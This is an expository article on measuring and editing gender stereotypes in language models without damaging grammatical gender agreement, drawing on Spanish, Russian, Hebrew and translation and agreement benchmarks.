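# Separating grammatical gender from social stereotype when editing language models

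## What are grammatical gender and gender stereotype, and what does it mean to edit them in a model?

Grammatical gender sorts a language's nouns into classes, most often two or three, and a noun's class determines the form of other words in the sentence. Spanish, Russian and Hebrew have it, while English has only a trace. A gender stereotype is an expectation about a person's gender based only on social association, such as the expectation that a nurse will be a woman. Language models learn to predict text from enormous quantities of it, and they pick up both grammatical gender and stereotypes from the same sentences. Researchers have several ways to edit a model's internals to try to remove the stereotypes. The main risk in English is that the model also stops distinguishing queens from kings, and in Spanish the edit may damage the model's grammar as well.

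### Agreement

"The old table" and "the old book" differ only in the noun in English, but all three words differ in Spanish, *la mesa vieja* and *el libro viejo*. *Mesa* is feminine, *libro* is masculine, and the article and adjective must match the noun, which linguists call agreement. Corbett's *Number of Genders* uses agreement as the defining test, so a language has gender only if words outside the noun change with the noun's class. Somewhat more than half of the 256 languages it surveys have no gender. In Russian, past-tense verbs show agreement. To say that something "lay on the table", a speaker uses *ležal* for a magazine (*žurnal*), *ležala* for a book (*kniga*) and *ležalo* for a letter (*pis´mo*). The sentences differ only in the noun and the verb form, so only the noun's class can explain the verb form.

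A language has grammatical gender only if other words change to agree with the noun. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has separate words for "boy" and "girl" but no grammatical gender, because nothing else in the sentence changes with them. A noun's ending isn't enough to establish its gender either. Russian *djadja*, "uncle", has the *-a* typical of feminine nouns but takes masculine agreement. In *Gender*, Kibort and Corbett describe the feature as inherent in nouns and contextual everywhere else, so an adjective or a verb has no gender of its own and takes the noun's. A model that writes Spanish from left to right therefore has to keep the gender of *mesa*, "table", available until it has written the last adjective that agrees with it. Often it needs the gender before it writes the noun, because the article *la* comes first.

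Sex usually determines the gender of nouns that denote people, but meaning does little to predict the gender of other nouns. Corbett notes in *Systems of Gender Assignment* that Russian *stul* (chair) is masculine, *taburetka* (stool) is feminine and *kreslo* (armchair) is neuter. The noun's pattern of endings does predict its gender. In the languages that linguists have studied carefully, rules of meaning and form together predict the gender of at least 85% of nouns. Where the two conflict, meaning takes priority, which is why *djadja* (uncle) is masculine despite its typically feminine ending. Grammatical gender therefore depends partly on a person's sex, so an edit that removed all information about sex from a model could break some grammatical agreement.

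By Corbett's test, English only just counts as having grammatical gender, because of the pronouns "he", "she" and "it", and this makes it unusual among languages. In *GKnow*, a benchmark of how language models handle gender in English, Veloso and Schütze (2026) take the more common view that English lacks grammatical gender. The label matters little, since English articles, adjectives and verbs never change with gender.

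Gender agreement is more extensive in some language families than in others. Michel gives the French example *la table ronde*, where the article and adjective agree with the noun, as does the pronoun in a later sentence, *Elle est ronde*, literally "she is round". Russian adds a neuter and six cases, the endings that show a noun's role in the sentence, and adjectives must match the noun in both case and gender. The *Gender* entry in Universal Dependencies, a scheme for annotating many languages consistently, lists adjectives, most numerals and some verb forms as marked for gender in Ancient Hebrew. *Hebrew is changing to become compatible with gender justice* (Janner-Klausner, 2022) reports that in modern Hebrew adjectives, most verb forms and even prepositions vary with gender, and that there is no neuter.

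| Family | Genders | What agrees | Example | Forms that show the gender of the speaker or addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance (Spanish, French) | masculine, feminine | articles, adjectives, participles, pronouns | French *la table ronde*, "the round table" | adjectives and participles: Spanish *estoy cansada*, "I am tired" (a woman speaking) |
| Slavic (Russian, Polish) | masculine, feminine, neuter | adjectives (also in case), past-tense verbs, pronouns | Russian *kniga ležala*, "the book lay" | past-tense verbs: Polish *dostałaś*, "you received" (to a woman) |
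| Semitic (Hebrew) | masculine, feminine | adjectives, most verb forms, most numerals, pronouns | *yidaber*, "he will speak"; *tedaber*, "she will speak" | present-tense and second-person verbs: *ani medaberet*, "I speak" (a woman speaking) |

The forms in the last column are hard for a model because the sentence may contain no noun to agree with. In *ani medaberet*, the verb agrees with the speaker's gender, which the model must infer from earlier text or guess. The output is also hard to score. Endings often combine gender with number and case, so a wrong Russian adjective may be an error of gender, case, or both. Usage also changes over time. Levon (2012) quotes the Academy of the Hebrew Language as observing that hardly anyone now uses *toxalna*, the feminine plural for "you will eat", so a Hebrew model that addresses several women with the masculine form may just be following current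 usage.

### A table, a queen and a nurse

The Real Academia Española (2020), which publishes the standard grammar and dictionary of Spanish, distinguishes grammatical gender, which is used for agreement, from semantic gender, which expresses contrasts of meaning such as sex. Every Spanish noun has grammatical gender. *Mesa* (table), *calle* (street) and *confianza* (trust) are feminine, while *cuadro* (picture), *tejado* (roof) and *dolor* (pain) are masculine, but their genders don't reflect any idea about women or men.

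*La reina*, "the queen", is feminine because the word means a woman, a reason that doesn't apply to *la mesa*, "the table". Veloso and Schütze call this factual gender. When a noun doesn't specify a person's gender, context can, as in "the doctor said she was late", where "she" is a gender cue.

The English word "nurse" doesn't specify gender, and the context may not either, but a Spanish translation normally has to use *el enfermero* or *la enfermera*. A model that picks *la enfermera* because nurses are usually women in its training text is relying on a stereotype. Such associations vary with time and culture, as Veloso and Schütze note, but the meaning of "queen" does not. In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) found the association between nurses and women in word vectors, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent words.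 When they placed English and Spanish words in one shared space, "nurse" was closer to *enfermera* than to *enfermero*.

The word *enfermera* is grammatically feminine and denotes a woman, and Zhou and colleagues warn against counting either fact as bias. The stereotype is in the choice of *enfermera* to translate "nurse". A model that translates "the tired nurse" as *la enfermera cansada* has assumed that the nurse is a woman, then correctly made the article and adjective agree with the noun. *El enfermero cansado* would be equally good Spanish. An edit that produced *la enfermero cansada* would replace the stereotype with a grammatical error.

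### Nouns that do not fit

Many Spanish nouns for people have a single form for both sexes. A pianist is *el pianista* or *la pianista*, and a journalist is *el periodista* or *la periodista*. Only the article and other agreeing words change, and here the article depends entirely on the person's sex. If an edit removes the model's information about that, the model can choose the article only by convention or stereotype. An edit aimed at one kind of gender is therefore most likely to disturb another when it affects these nouns.

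Other nouns keep the same gender whatever the person's sex. *La víctima*, "the victim", is feminine even when the victim is a man, and the Real Academia Española explains that adding a word for "male" doesn't change the noun's gender. The participle *trasladada* is therefore correctly feminine in *la víctima, un varón de cuarenta años, fue trasladada al hospital* ("the victim, a man of forty, was taken to hospital"). Pronouns don't always follow the noun's gender. German *Mädchen*, "girl", is neuter and must take a neuter article, but a pronoun in the next sentence may be either "it" or "she". A test of agreement that relies on distant pronouns may thus mark a correct choice as an error.

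The French noun *une sentinelle*, "a sentry", also has a grammatical gender that conflicts with the stereotype. Larousse's *Traduction de sentinelle* lists it as feminine, and one of its examples has burglars posting a man as lookout. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) collected 200 such nouns in French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. They used the nouns in prompts for three image generators and compared the images with those produced for the English equivalents. Among images that showed a recognisable man or woman, masculine nouns produced men in 73%, compared with 22% in English, and feminine nouns produced women in 38%, compared with 28% in English.

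So grammatical class alone seems to affect how a generator depicts a person, even against the stereotype. However, the French prompts also contained words that agreed with the noun's gender, such as *engagé* or *engagée* for "engaged", so the noun was not the only signal. Some items also hardly name a person, such as *un commérage*, which means a piece of gossip, not someone who gossips. Still, the masculine and feminine effects differ strikingly, perhaps partly because the masculine is also used for people in general.

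That second role is the masculine default. In Spanish, *los españoles* includes Spanish women, and a man and a woman who live together live *juntos*, a masculine form. The Real Academia Española, responding to a government request for a study of inclusive language in the constitution, argues that this is basically a matter of grammar. It cites an article of the constitution in which a feminine noun for "structure" and a masculine noun for "functioning" share the masculine plural adjective *democráticos*, though neither noun refers to a person. Others think the convention hides women. On either view, when a model translates "lawyer" as *abogado*, the cause may be the convention, a belief-like association of law with men, or both, and a single output isn't enough to determine which. "Nurse" is more revealing because the convention favors the masculine form while the stereotype favors the feminine.

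Social facts affect even the convention that a masculine plural can include women. According to the Real Academia Española, *los enfermeros* rarely includes women, because nursing has traditionally been women's work. Social facts have also shaped which forms exist. Spanish speakers first used *diputado*, "member of parliament", only for men, then called women *la diputado*, and finally *la diputada*. For nurses, the feminine *la enfermera* came before *el enfermero*. The forms speakers had reason to use depended on who did each job, so some of what looks like grammar in a model's training text reflects the labour market.

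### Two edits

A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises that list layer by layer as it processes the sentence. The intermediate vectors are called activations, and each is a point in a space with many dimensions. Properties of words often vary along lines in this space, called directions. For example, moving a point one way along a gender direction makes it more like the vectors of feminine words, while moving it the other way makes it more like those of masculine words.

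Zhou and colleagues found a direction for semantic gender by taking pairs such as *mujer* and *hombre* ("woman" and "man"), subtracting one vector from the other, and finding the main direction of these differences. They used another method for grammatical gender because a noun like "water" has no masculine counterpart to subtract. They gathered about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and fitted the direction that best separated the two groups.

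Once a researcher has a direction *d*, scaled to length 1, the simplest edit is to delete it. This is ablation of a direction:

x' = x − (x·d)d

Here *x* is the original vector and *x'* the edited one. The product *x·d*, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, measures how far *x* extends along *d*, and with which sign. The formula subtracts that much of *d* from *x*. The product of *x'* and *d* is then x·d − (x·d)(d·d), which is zero because d·d = 1. The part of *x* at right angles to *d* doesn't change. Researchers also speak of ablating a neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), which means replacing its output with zero or an average value.

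Steering adds to the vector instead:

x' = x + αd

Steering adds the same number α, which can be positive or negative, to every word's reading along *d*. This preserves the differences between the words' readings, whereas ablation gives every word the same reading.

Neither edit is selective by itself, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that on a line from masculine (negative) to feminine (positive), *reina* scores 0.8 and *rey*, "king", scores −0.8, while "nurse" scores 0.3 and "engineer" −0.3. Ablation sets all four to zero, which removes the stereotype from "nurse" but also removes the difference between queen and king on that line. Steering with α = −0.3 moves "nurse" to zero and keeps queen and king apart, but it also moves "engineer" to −0.6, twice as masculine as before. A selective edit would need a direction that captures the stereotype separately from factual gender, or a rule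 for choosing which words to edit. Two more elaborate tools build on these operations. Concept erasure removes whatever a simple classifier could use to recover a property. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many separate features, which researchers can switch off or turn up.

### Three senses of entanglement

Whether an edit can change only the target property depends on how that property is connected to others. Researchers call properties entangled when changing one also changes another. Entanglement can have quite different causes, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

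Textual entanglement means that grammatical gender and stereotype occur together in the training data. In Spanish, it comes from the grammar as well as from how often nurses in the text are women. An English sentence about a nurse often doesn't indicate gender, but in Spanish the article, the noun's ending and any adjective usually do. Agreement is therefore one of the main ways a model could learn who tends to be a nurse. The model might still represent the grammar and the stereotype separately, so textual entanglement makes it likely, but not certain, that the model mixes them. The natural response is to rebalance the training text.

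Geometric entanglement means that the directions overlap. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Zhou and colleagues obtained 0.389 between semantic and grammatical gender, an angle of about 67 degrees. With the formulas above, this value gives a rough estimate of how much an edit to semantic gender also changes grammatical gender. Suppose a feminine noun's vector has a component of 1 along the grammatical direction and no other component. Ablating the semantic direction reduces the grammatical component to 1 − 0.389², or about 0.85. Steering can change it more, since a push of α along the semantic direction shifts the grammatical component by 0.389α. A push of more than about 2.6 in the opposite direction would move the noun to the masculine side.

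These calculations use vectors that give each word one fixed position, and a language model's activations may be arranged differently. A weaker reading also doesn't always lead to a wrong article. If later layers use only the sign of a noun's reading, 0.85 works as well as 1.

Mechanistic entanglement means that the same neurons or attention heads compute both properties. Veloso and Schütze report it for stereotype and factual gender in English, in Llama-3.1-8b and Olmo-7b, where switching off the neurons most relevant to stereotyped predictions sharply reduced correct factual ones. This can occur without geometric overlap, because one attention head can write two properties into the vector along directions at right angles. Ablating the head would then damage both properties, while ablating one direction might remove just one. Geometric overlap can also occur without mechanistic entanglement,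 when separate components write along overlapping directions.

### Why English is not enough

Can ablation, steering or concept erasure stop a model from associating "nurse" with the feminine *enfermera*, while leaving the agreement of articles, adjectives and verbs intact? Most research on gender in language models uses English, which can show whether "queen" keeps its feminine meaning after an edit aimed at "nurse" but shows almost nothing about agreement. An edit that removed all gender from an English model would visibly damage mostly pronouns and words such as "queen". English also has no grammatically gendered nouns for objects, such as Spanish *la mesa* ("the table"), so it cannot show whether an edit aimed at people also disturbs the gender of those nouns.

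The usual English measure of bias also fails in Spanish. As Zhou and colleagues explain, it treats a word's component along the gender direction as the bias itself. That is reasonable for "nurse", whose component should be zero. But for *enfermero* and *enfermera*, it would count correct grammatical gender as bias, and an edit that reduced both components to zero would get a perfect score even though it erased the difference between a male nurse and a female one.

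Successful editing would also look different in English and Spanish. An English model can leave gender out by writing "the nurse" or "they". Spanish has ways around the choice, such as referring to nursing staff, but an ordinary sentence about one nurse needs *enfermero* or *enfermera*, and the words around it must agree. The edited model still has to choose a gender there. The edit should change how much the occupation influences that choice when no cue settles it.

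## How can one tell that an edit removed the stereotype and spared the grammar?

Researchers need to measure both stereotype and grammar, because a useless edit can do well on either test alone. If an edit made a Spanish model pick masculine and feminine endings at random, the model would no longer prefer *la enfermera* to *el enfermero*, and the edit would get a perfect score on a test of stereotypes. An edit that changed nothing would pass every test of agreement. Both scores also need to come from the same edited model, at the same strength of edit. Otherwise the good stereotype score could come from a strong push along a gender direction and the good grammar score from a weak one.

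### Four sentences

An edit can damage a model's handling of gender in more than one way, so the test needs four parts. The Spanish frame *llegó empapado* or *llegó empapada* ("arrived soaked"), where the participle has to agree with the subject in gender, can illustrate all four.

| Part | First version | Second version | After a good edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inanimate noun | *La maleta llegó empapada*, "the suitcase arrived soaked" | *La maleta llegó empapado* (ungrammatical) | no change |
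| Noun of factual gender | *La reina llegó empapada*, "the queen arrived soaked" | *La reina llegó empapado* (ungrammatical) | no change |
| Person with a gender cue | *Él es enfermero y llegó empapado*, "he is a nurse and arrived soaked" | *Él es enfermera y llegó empapada* (clashes with "he") | no change, or better |
| Person with no cue | *Un enfermero llegó empapado*, "a nurse arrived soaked" (a man) | *Una enfermera llegó empapada* (a woman) | the occupation no longer affects the choice |

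To score a row, a researcher takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each version and subtracts the second from the first. In the first three rows, the score should be positive before the edit and about as large after it. A drop in the suitcase row means the edit has affected grammar unrelated to people. A drop in the queen row means the model has lost part of the meaning of "queen". The third row shows whether the model still uses the pronoun. A good edit may raise that score, because a stereotype sometimes outweighs a cue in unedited models.

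The fourth row needs more care because both versions are correct Spanish. Suppose a model scores −1 for "nurse" and +3 for "engineer", where positive numbers favor the masculine. The average of +1 is the masculine default, and the gap of 4 between the occupations is the stereotype. An edit that moved both scores to +1 would remove the stereotype and leave the default. Steering that subtracted 1 from each would give −2 and +2, which brings the average to 0 but leaves the gap at 4. Whether to remove the default too is partly a question about Spanish usage, so the default should be scored separately.

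The fourth row also tests grammar, since *una enfermero llegó empapada* should stay improbable. The English benchmarks GKnow and DiFair already score stereotype separately from factual gender, but they have no equivalent of the suitcase row.

### Rewriting the training text

An early study that measured both stereotyping and grammar changed the training text rather than the model's internals. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) added to each sentence about a man a copy about a woman, and vice versa, so that a model would be trained on both. In English, swapping "he" and "she" is mostly enough. In Spanish, changing only the noun makes the sentence ungrammatical. *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("the German engineer is very skilled") becomes *el ingeniera alemán es muy experto*,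 in which the article and both adjectives are wrong. The correct version, *la ingeniera alemana es muy experta*, changes four of the six words. In Hebrew, verbs may have to change as well.

The difficulty is to work out which words should follow the noun. The method starts from a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on, so that *el* and *alemán* both hang from *ingeniero*. It changes the noun's tag from masculine to feminine and then infers the other tags with a Markov random field, a probability model that scores neighbouring items together:

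Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

Here *m* is the list of grammatical tags, *T* the tree, *p* the parts of speech and ℓ the type of link. The product runs over every link in the tree. The factor ψ, which the model learns from annotated text, is large when the tags of two linked words fit together. The factor φ favors keeping a word's old tag. It equals α, a number greater than 1, if the tag stays the same, and 1 if it changes.

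*Alemán* is linked only to the noun, so it shows how the two factors compete. Once the noun is feminine, keeping the adjective masculine has weight α·ψ(masculine, feminine), and changing it has weight ψ(feminine, feminine). The adjective changes if ψ(feminine, feminine) is more than α times ψ(masculine, feminine). Zmigrod and colleagues set α to about 2.7. Because a tree has no loops, a standard algorithm can find the most probable tags for the whole sentence exactly. A second model then produces the new forms, such as *experta* from *experto*.

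The random field makes some errors because it uses only parts of speech and links, not the words themselves. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor*, "he is an engineer and a writer", it may change *ingeniero* and leave *escritor*, because two nouns joined by "and" don't normally need the same gender and the tree doesn't show that both describe one person. Native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand for comparison. The simpler version of the method found 74% of the necessary tag changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew, and 93% and 87% of the changes it made were right. Its errors were usually words it left unchanged, which put some broken agreement into the training text.

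For the main experiment, Zmigrod and colleagues took a million Wikipedia sentences in each of Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. They trained a small language model on the original text, another on text with gendered words naively swapped, and a third on text that their method had re-inflected. Their Spanish example gives the logarithm of each phrase's probability:

| Phrase | Original text | Naive swap | Re-inflected text |
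|---|---|---|---|
| *el ingeniero bueno*, "the good engineer" (man) | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| *la ingeniera buena* (woman) | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| *el ingeniera bueno* (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |
| *la ingeniero buena* (ungrammatical) | −33.2 | −32.8 | −33.6 |
| Stereotyping | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Grammaticality | 3.25 | 0.25 | 4.05 |

The stereotyping score is the first row minus the second. A score of 3.7 means that the model assigns the male engineer about 40 times the probability of the female one, and 2.0 means about 7 times. (The paper prints 6.2 for the naive swap, but its own log-probabilities give 3.8.) The grammaticality score is the average of two differences, the first row minus the third and the second minus the fourth. After the naive swap, the model gave *el ingeniera bueno* about twice the probability of the correct phrase. Measuring only stereotyping would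 have shown that the swap did nothing useful for this phrase, but not that it broke the grammar.

Re-inflection reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 across the four languages, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. In Spanish, French and Italian, it reduced grammaticality less than the naive swap did, and in some cases the resulting model was more grammatical than the one trained on the original text. Hebrew was the exception, so the abstract's phrase "without any sacrifice to grammaticality" is too strong. Zmigrod and colleagues point out that their method was also less accurate in Hebrew.

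Of the four sentences above, the study covers only the no-cue row, including agreement within it. It has no test phrases with suitcases, queens or pronoun cues. The engineer's score also mixes stereotype with masculine default, although a separate check on Spanish words that lean towards men or women suggests that both groups moved towards balance. One test phrase, *el ingeniero mal*, has an adverb where Spanish requires *malo*, "bad". In the same year, Habash, Bouamor and Chung published related work on identifying gender in Arabic text and re-inflecting the text to suit, with machine translation as the application.

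### Measures from translation

Translating from English into Spanish shows which gender a model chooses for a person. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences in which a pronoun nearly always indicates the gender of a person named by occupation. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", "her" refers to the doctor, so the Spanish should begin *La doctora*. One program matches the English occupation to its translation, and another identifies the gender of the translated word.

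Stanovsky and colleagues report three numbers. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the system gets the gender right. ΔG is the F1 score on men minus the F1 score on women. ΔS is the F1 score on sentences that fit the stereotype, such as one with a female nurse, minus the F1 score on those that contradict it. F1 combines the share of masculine (or feminine) cases a system found with the share of its masculine (or feminine) answers that were right.

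*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) uses two more measures. Minimal Pair Accuracy is the share of sentence pairs, differing only in "he" or "she", for which both translations are correct. Prior Bias is how often the translation is masculine when the pronoun is replaced with "they".

An invented example shows how these measures can disagree. Eight test sentences pair each of four occupations once with "she" and once with "he". System A translates "nurse" correctly both times, but always makes the housekeeper a woman and the engineer and mechanic men. When "they" replaces the pronoun, it follows the stereotype for all four occupations. System B always uses the masculine.

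| Measure | System A (stereotyped) | System B (always masculine) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 of 8 = 62.5% | 4 of 8 = 50% |
| ΔS | 100 − 20 = 80 | 33 − 33 = 0 |
| ΔG | 66.7 − 57.1 = 9.5 | 66.7 − 0 = 66.7 |
| Minimal Pair Accuracy | 1 of 4 = 25% | 0 of 4 = 0% |
| Prior Bias (masculine share) | 2 of 4 = 50% | 4 of 4 = 100% |

For ΔG, System A gives five masculine answers and correctly identifies three of the four men, so its masculine F1 is 66.7. It gives three feminine answers and correctly identifies two of the four women, so its feminine F1 is 57.1. For ΔS, the table averages the F1 of the two genders within each set of sentences.

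System B has a perfect ΔS because its output doesn't depend on occupation or anything else. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations showed a similar pattern in 2019, with the lowest ΔS (5.3) and the highest ΔG (49.4) of all the commercial systems and languages that Stanovsky and colleagues compared. An edit that pushed a model towards the masculine could therefore appear to remove its stereotypes. A low ΔG can also hide stereotyping, because mistakes about male nurses and female engineers partly cancel. Google Translate's Hebrew, for example, had a ΔG of only 7.9 but a ΔS of 37.8.

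Accuracy counts guesses that happen to be right. When translating into Italian, the Llama 2 model that Manna and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 48.9% but a Minimal Pair Accuracy of 13.1%, so it seldom changed its answer correctly when the pronoun changed. Minimal Pair Accuracy is the best of these measures for the third row of the four-part test, but it doesn't measure what the model does without a cue. Prior Bias does, but only as an average, so System A's 50% looks ideal even though the occupation decides every answer. To detect a stereotype, researchers would have to report Prior Bias separately for each occupation.

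Real translation models can also follow pronoun cues well while keeping a strong masculine default. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to Spanish, French and German. TowerPlus, a model tuned for translation, got 87.0% of the Spanish pairs right, the best result of the five models, but had the strongest masculine default, 92.8%. GemmaX2 got 72.2% of pairs right with a default of 73.4%. An edit that weakened the default would therefore not necessarily help a model use pronouns.

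None of the five measures checks agreement beyond the word for the occupation and perhaps its article. One translation in the WinoMT study reads *Al conserje no le gusta el panadero porque ella siempre desordena la cocina*, "the janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen". The word for the baker is masculine, but the pronoun is feminine. WinoMT counts this as an error because the baker should be a woman, but it would pass a translation with *la panadera* followed by a masculine adjective. This may matter little in unedited models, because article and noun agreed 97% to 100% of the time in the outputs that Manna and colleagues examined, but agreement may not be as reliable after an edit.

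The automatic scoring also makes errors. It agreed with human judgments on 87% of annotations, close to the 90% on which the annotators agreed with one another. The problems vary by language. Hebrew spells the male and female "baker" identically without vowel marks, and the French article *l'* is the same for both genders. When the software finds no gender, accuracy counts the sentence as wrong, while Prior Bias excludes it. This affected 9% to 13% of the Italian sentences that Manna and colleagues scored. An edit that produced more garbled words could therefore lower accuracy without changing Prior Bias.

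General translation scores don't show whether an edit removed the stereotype and spared the grammar. BLEU counts the words and word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, chrF does the same with characters, and COMET is a trained model that predicts human ratings of quality. Suppose the English is "the tired nurse arrived late" and the reference is *la enfermera cansada llegó tarde*. The correct masculine version, *el enfermero cansado llegó tarde*, shares two of its five words with the reference. The ungrammatical *la enfermera cansado llegó tarde* shares four, so it scores higher on BLEU and chrF. COMET may do better on such a sentence, but it combines all kinds of translation error into one number. General quality can also improve when gender accuracy does not. Further training on translation data had made TowerBase a better translator than Llama 2, yet Manna and colleagues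 measured slightly lower gender accuracy for TowerBase, 47.4% against 48.9%.

### Does EuroGEST confuse the two genders?

A stereotype test can also work within one language. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, produced about 71,000 sentences in 30 European languages, each tied to one of 16 stereotypes, such as that women are empathetic or that men are leaders. Where the language allows it, they compare two versions of a first-person sentence, such as Slovak *Som emotívny* and *Som emotívna*, "I am emotional" from a man and from a woman. Each pair yields the masculine version's share of the probability:

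r = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓₘ − ℓ_f))

ℓₘ and ℓ_f are the average log-probabilities per token of the masculine and feminine versions. In the paper, the subtraction is reversed, which would give the feminine share. The overall stereotype rate is the average *r* on sentences about masculine stereotypes divided by the average on sentences about feminine ones. If the averages are 0.72 and 0.60, the rate is 1.2. If both are 0.8, the rate is 1, which means no stereotyping, even though the model strongly prefers the masculine. The measure thus separates stereotype from default, as the fourth row of the four-part test requires.

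Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, criticise EuroGEST for equating grammatical gender with semantic gender. Rowe and colleagues built the dataset in a way that mostly answers this objection. Its sentences are in the first person, so a gendered ending normally agrees with the speaker, and a feminine form does indicate a woman. The objection would be serious if the sentences contained adjectives that agreed with nouns like *mesa*, "table". Many sentences show no gender, such as Italian *Ho fondato la mia azienda quando avevo 18 anni*, "I started my own company when I was 18". For these, the test adds a frame such as "he said" or "she said". Professional translators agreed with the gender labels on 94.5% of the sentences they checked in languages that mark gender.

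Part of the criticism is still valid. The software accepts two translations as a gendered pair if they differ by at most two letters in one word, and it doesn't check that the word describes the speaker. In sentences about romantic partners, the word that changes sometimes describes the partner, because the translation program made a male speaker's partner female. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge these cases, along with pairs that differ only because of random variation in translation. The same rule discards sentences in which several words are marked for gender, and Slavic languages lost the most sentences at that stage.

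EuroGEST's main weakness as a test of edits is that it doesn't measure whether the model still gets agreement right. Both versions of every valid pair are grammatical, so a model that chose endings at random would get a stereotype rate of 1. The result needs a separate measurement of agreement.

### Tests of agreement

Linguists test agreement with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect and of which only one is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest collection, with more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages, generated from annotated text. In one French pair, *l'argent* ("the money") is followed by either *n'est jamais arrivé* ("never arrived") or the incorrect *n'est jamais arrivée*. Like the suitcase sentence, this pair tests gender agreement.

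MultiBLiMP has limits for this purpose. It tests whether subjects agree with verbs and participles, but leaves out articles and adjectives inside the noun phrase, where Spanish most often marks gender. Its pairs cover number and person as well as gender, and a researcher would have to sort the subjects into inanimate nouns, nouns with gender in their definition (such as "queen") and nouns with only a stereotype (such as "nurse"). Unedited models also do very well in some languages. Llama 3 70B scores 98.2% in Spanish and 98.6% in Russian over all types of agreement, compared with 94.5% in Arabic and 90.0% in Hebrew. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the test "fairly simple", since small models average 95.8% on European languages.

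With scores that close to 100%, an edit could weaken agreement considerably before accuracy fell. Jumelet and colleagues also report a more sensitive measure, the average difference in log-probability between the correct and the incorrect sentence. If an edit reduced that difference from 6 to 1 on every pair, accuracy would stay at 100%, but the correct sentence would go from about 400 times as likely as the incorrect one to less than 3 times as likely. The comparison also needs the right baseline, because retraining a model to debias it may weaken agreement for reasons unrelated to gender. Among models of the same size and family, those trained further after the main phase scored 3.3 points lower.

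Tests for single languages are more detailed. *RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024) contains 45,000 Russian pairs made by altering real sentences. Some have gender errors between subject and predicate, between a noun and its adjective or determiner, or between a relative pronoun and the noun it refers back to. Others add a distracting noun near the verb. Linguistics students judged 96.5% of the sampled noun-phrase pairs valid. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) tests Romanian adjectives, participles and the gender of nouns. At least 50 native speakers judged each of its 493 handwritten pairs, a check that MultiBLiMP lacks. On pairs with a clear grammatical error, they chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. None of these collections covers Hebrew or Arabic adjectives.

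No debiasing study appears to have reported results on any of these agreement benchmarks. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) combines changes to a model's internals with minimal pairs, including some for pronoun gender. In its Russian example, the past-tense verb changes along with the pronoun, with *xodil* for a man and *xodila* for a woman, both meaning "walked". But its interventions target grammar rather than stereotype, and it uses the pairs to confirm that the interventions work.

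Xiao and Li propose a two-part score for edits to Spanish and French word vectors. One part measures how far an edit reduces gender in inanimate nouns, and the other measures how well it preserves differences such as that between *actor* and *actriz*. They want to remove grammatical gender and keep gender in occupations, which is the reverse of removing a stereotype, but their way of combining the parts would still be useful. They take the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is zero if either part is zero. If *a* were stereotype removal and *b* were preserved agreement, each on a scale from 0 to 1, an edit that randomised every ending and an edit that changed nothing would both score at or near zero.

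## How mixed are the two signals in a model's word vectors?

Programs learn a word's vector from the words that appear near it in text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Because some words change form to agree with a noun's gender, nouns of the same gender appear near some of the same forms. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) give an Italian example in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* The masculine noun *viaggio* ("journey") appears near *lungo* ("long") and *durato* ("lasted"), while the feminine noun *gita* ("trip") appears near the feminine forms *lunga* and *durata*. Most of the ten words closest to *gita* were feminine, and *viaggio* was not among the ten, although in English "journey" is among the ten words closest to "trip".

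In Italian, words for women and feminine nouns for objects both appear with feminine forms such as *la* ("the") and *lunga* ("long"), which brings their vectors closer together. Gonen and colleagues scored Italian nouns along the line from *lei* ("she") to *lui* ("he"). *Secolo* ("century") scored 0.073 towards "he", and *zuppa* ("soup") scored 0.079 towards "she". On the corresponding English line, "manager" scored 0.06 towards "he" and "nurse" 0.10 towards "she". The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but grammatical gender apparently moves *zuppa* almost as far towards "she" as stereotype moves "nurse".

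The two signals may also mix because speakers choose different adjectives for things with feminine nouns, not just different forms of the same adjectives. In an experiment by Boroditsky and Schmidt, German speakers described bridges (*Brücke*, feminine) with stereotypically feminine adjectives, and Spanish speakers (*puente*, masculine) used stereotypically masculine ones. Later attempts failed to replicate this result. If people do write this way, grammatical gender carries a stereotype that putting every adjective into the same form wouldn't remove.

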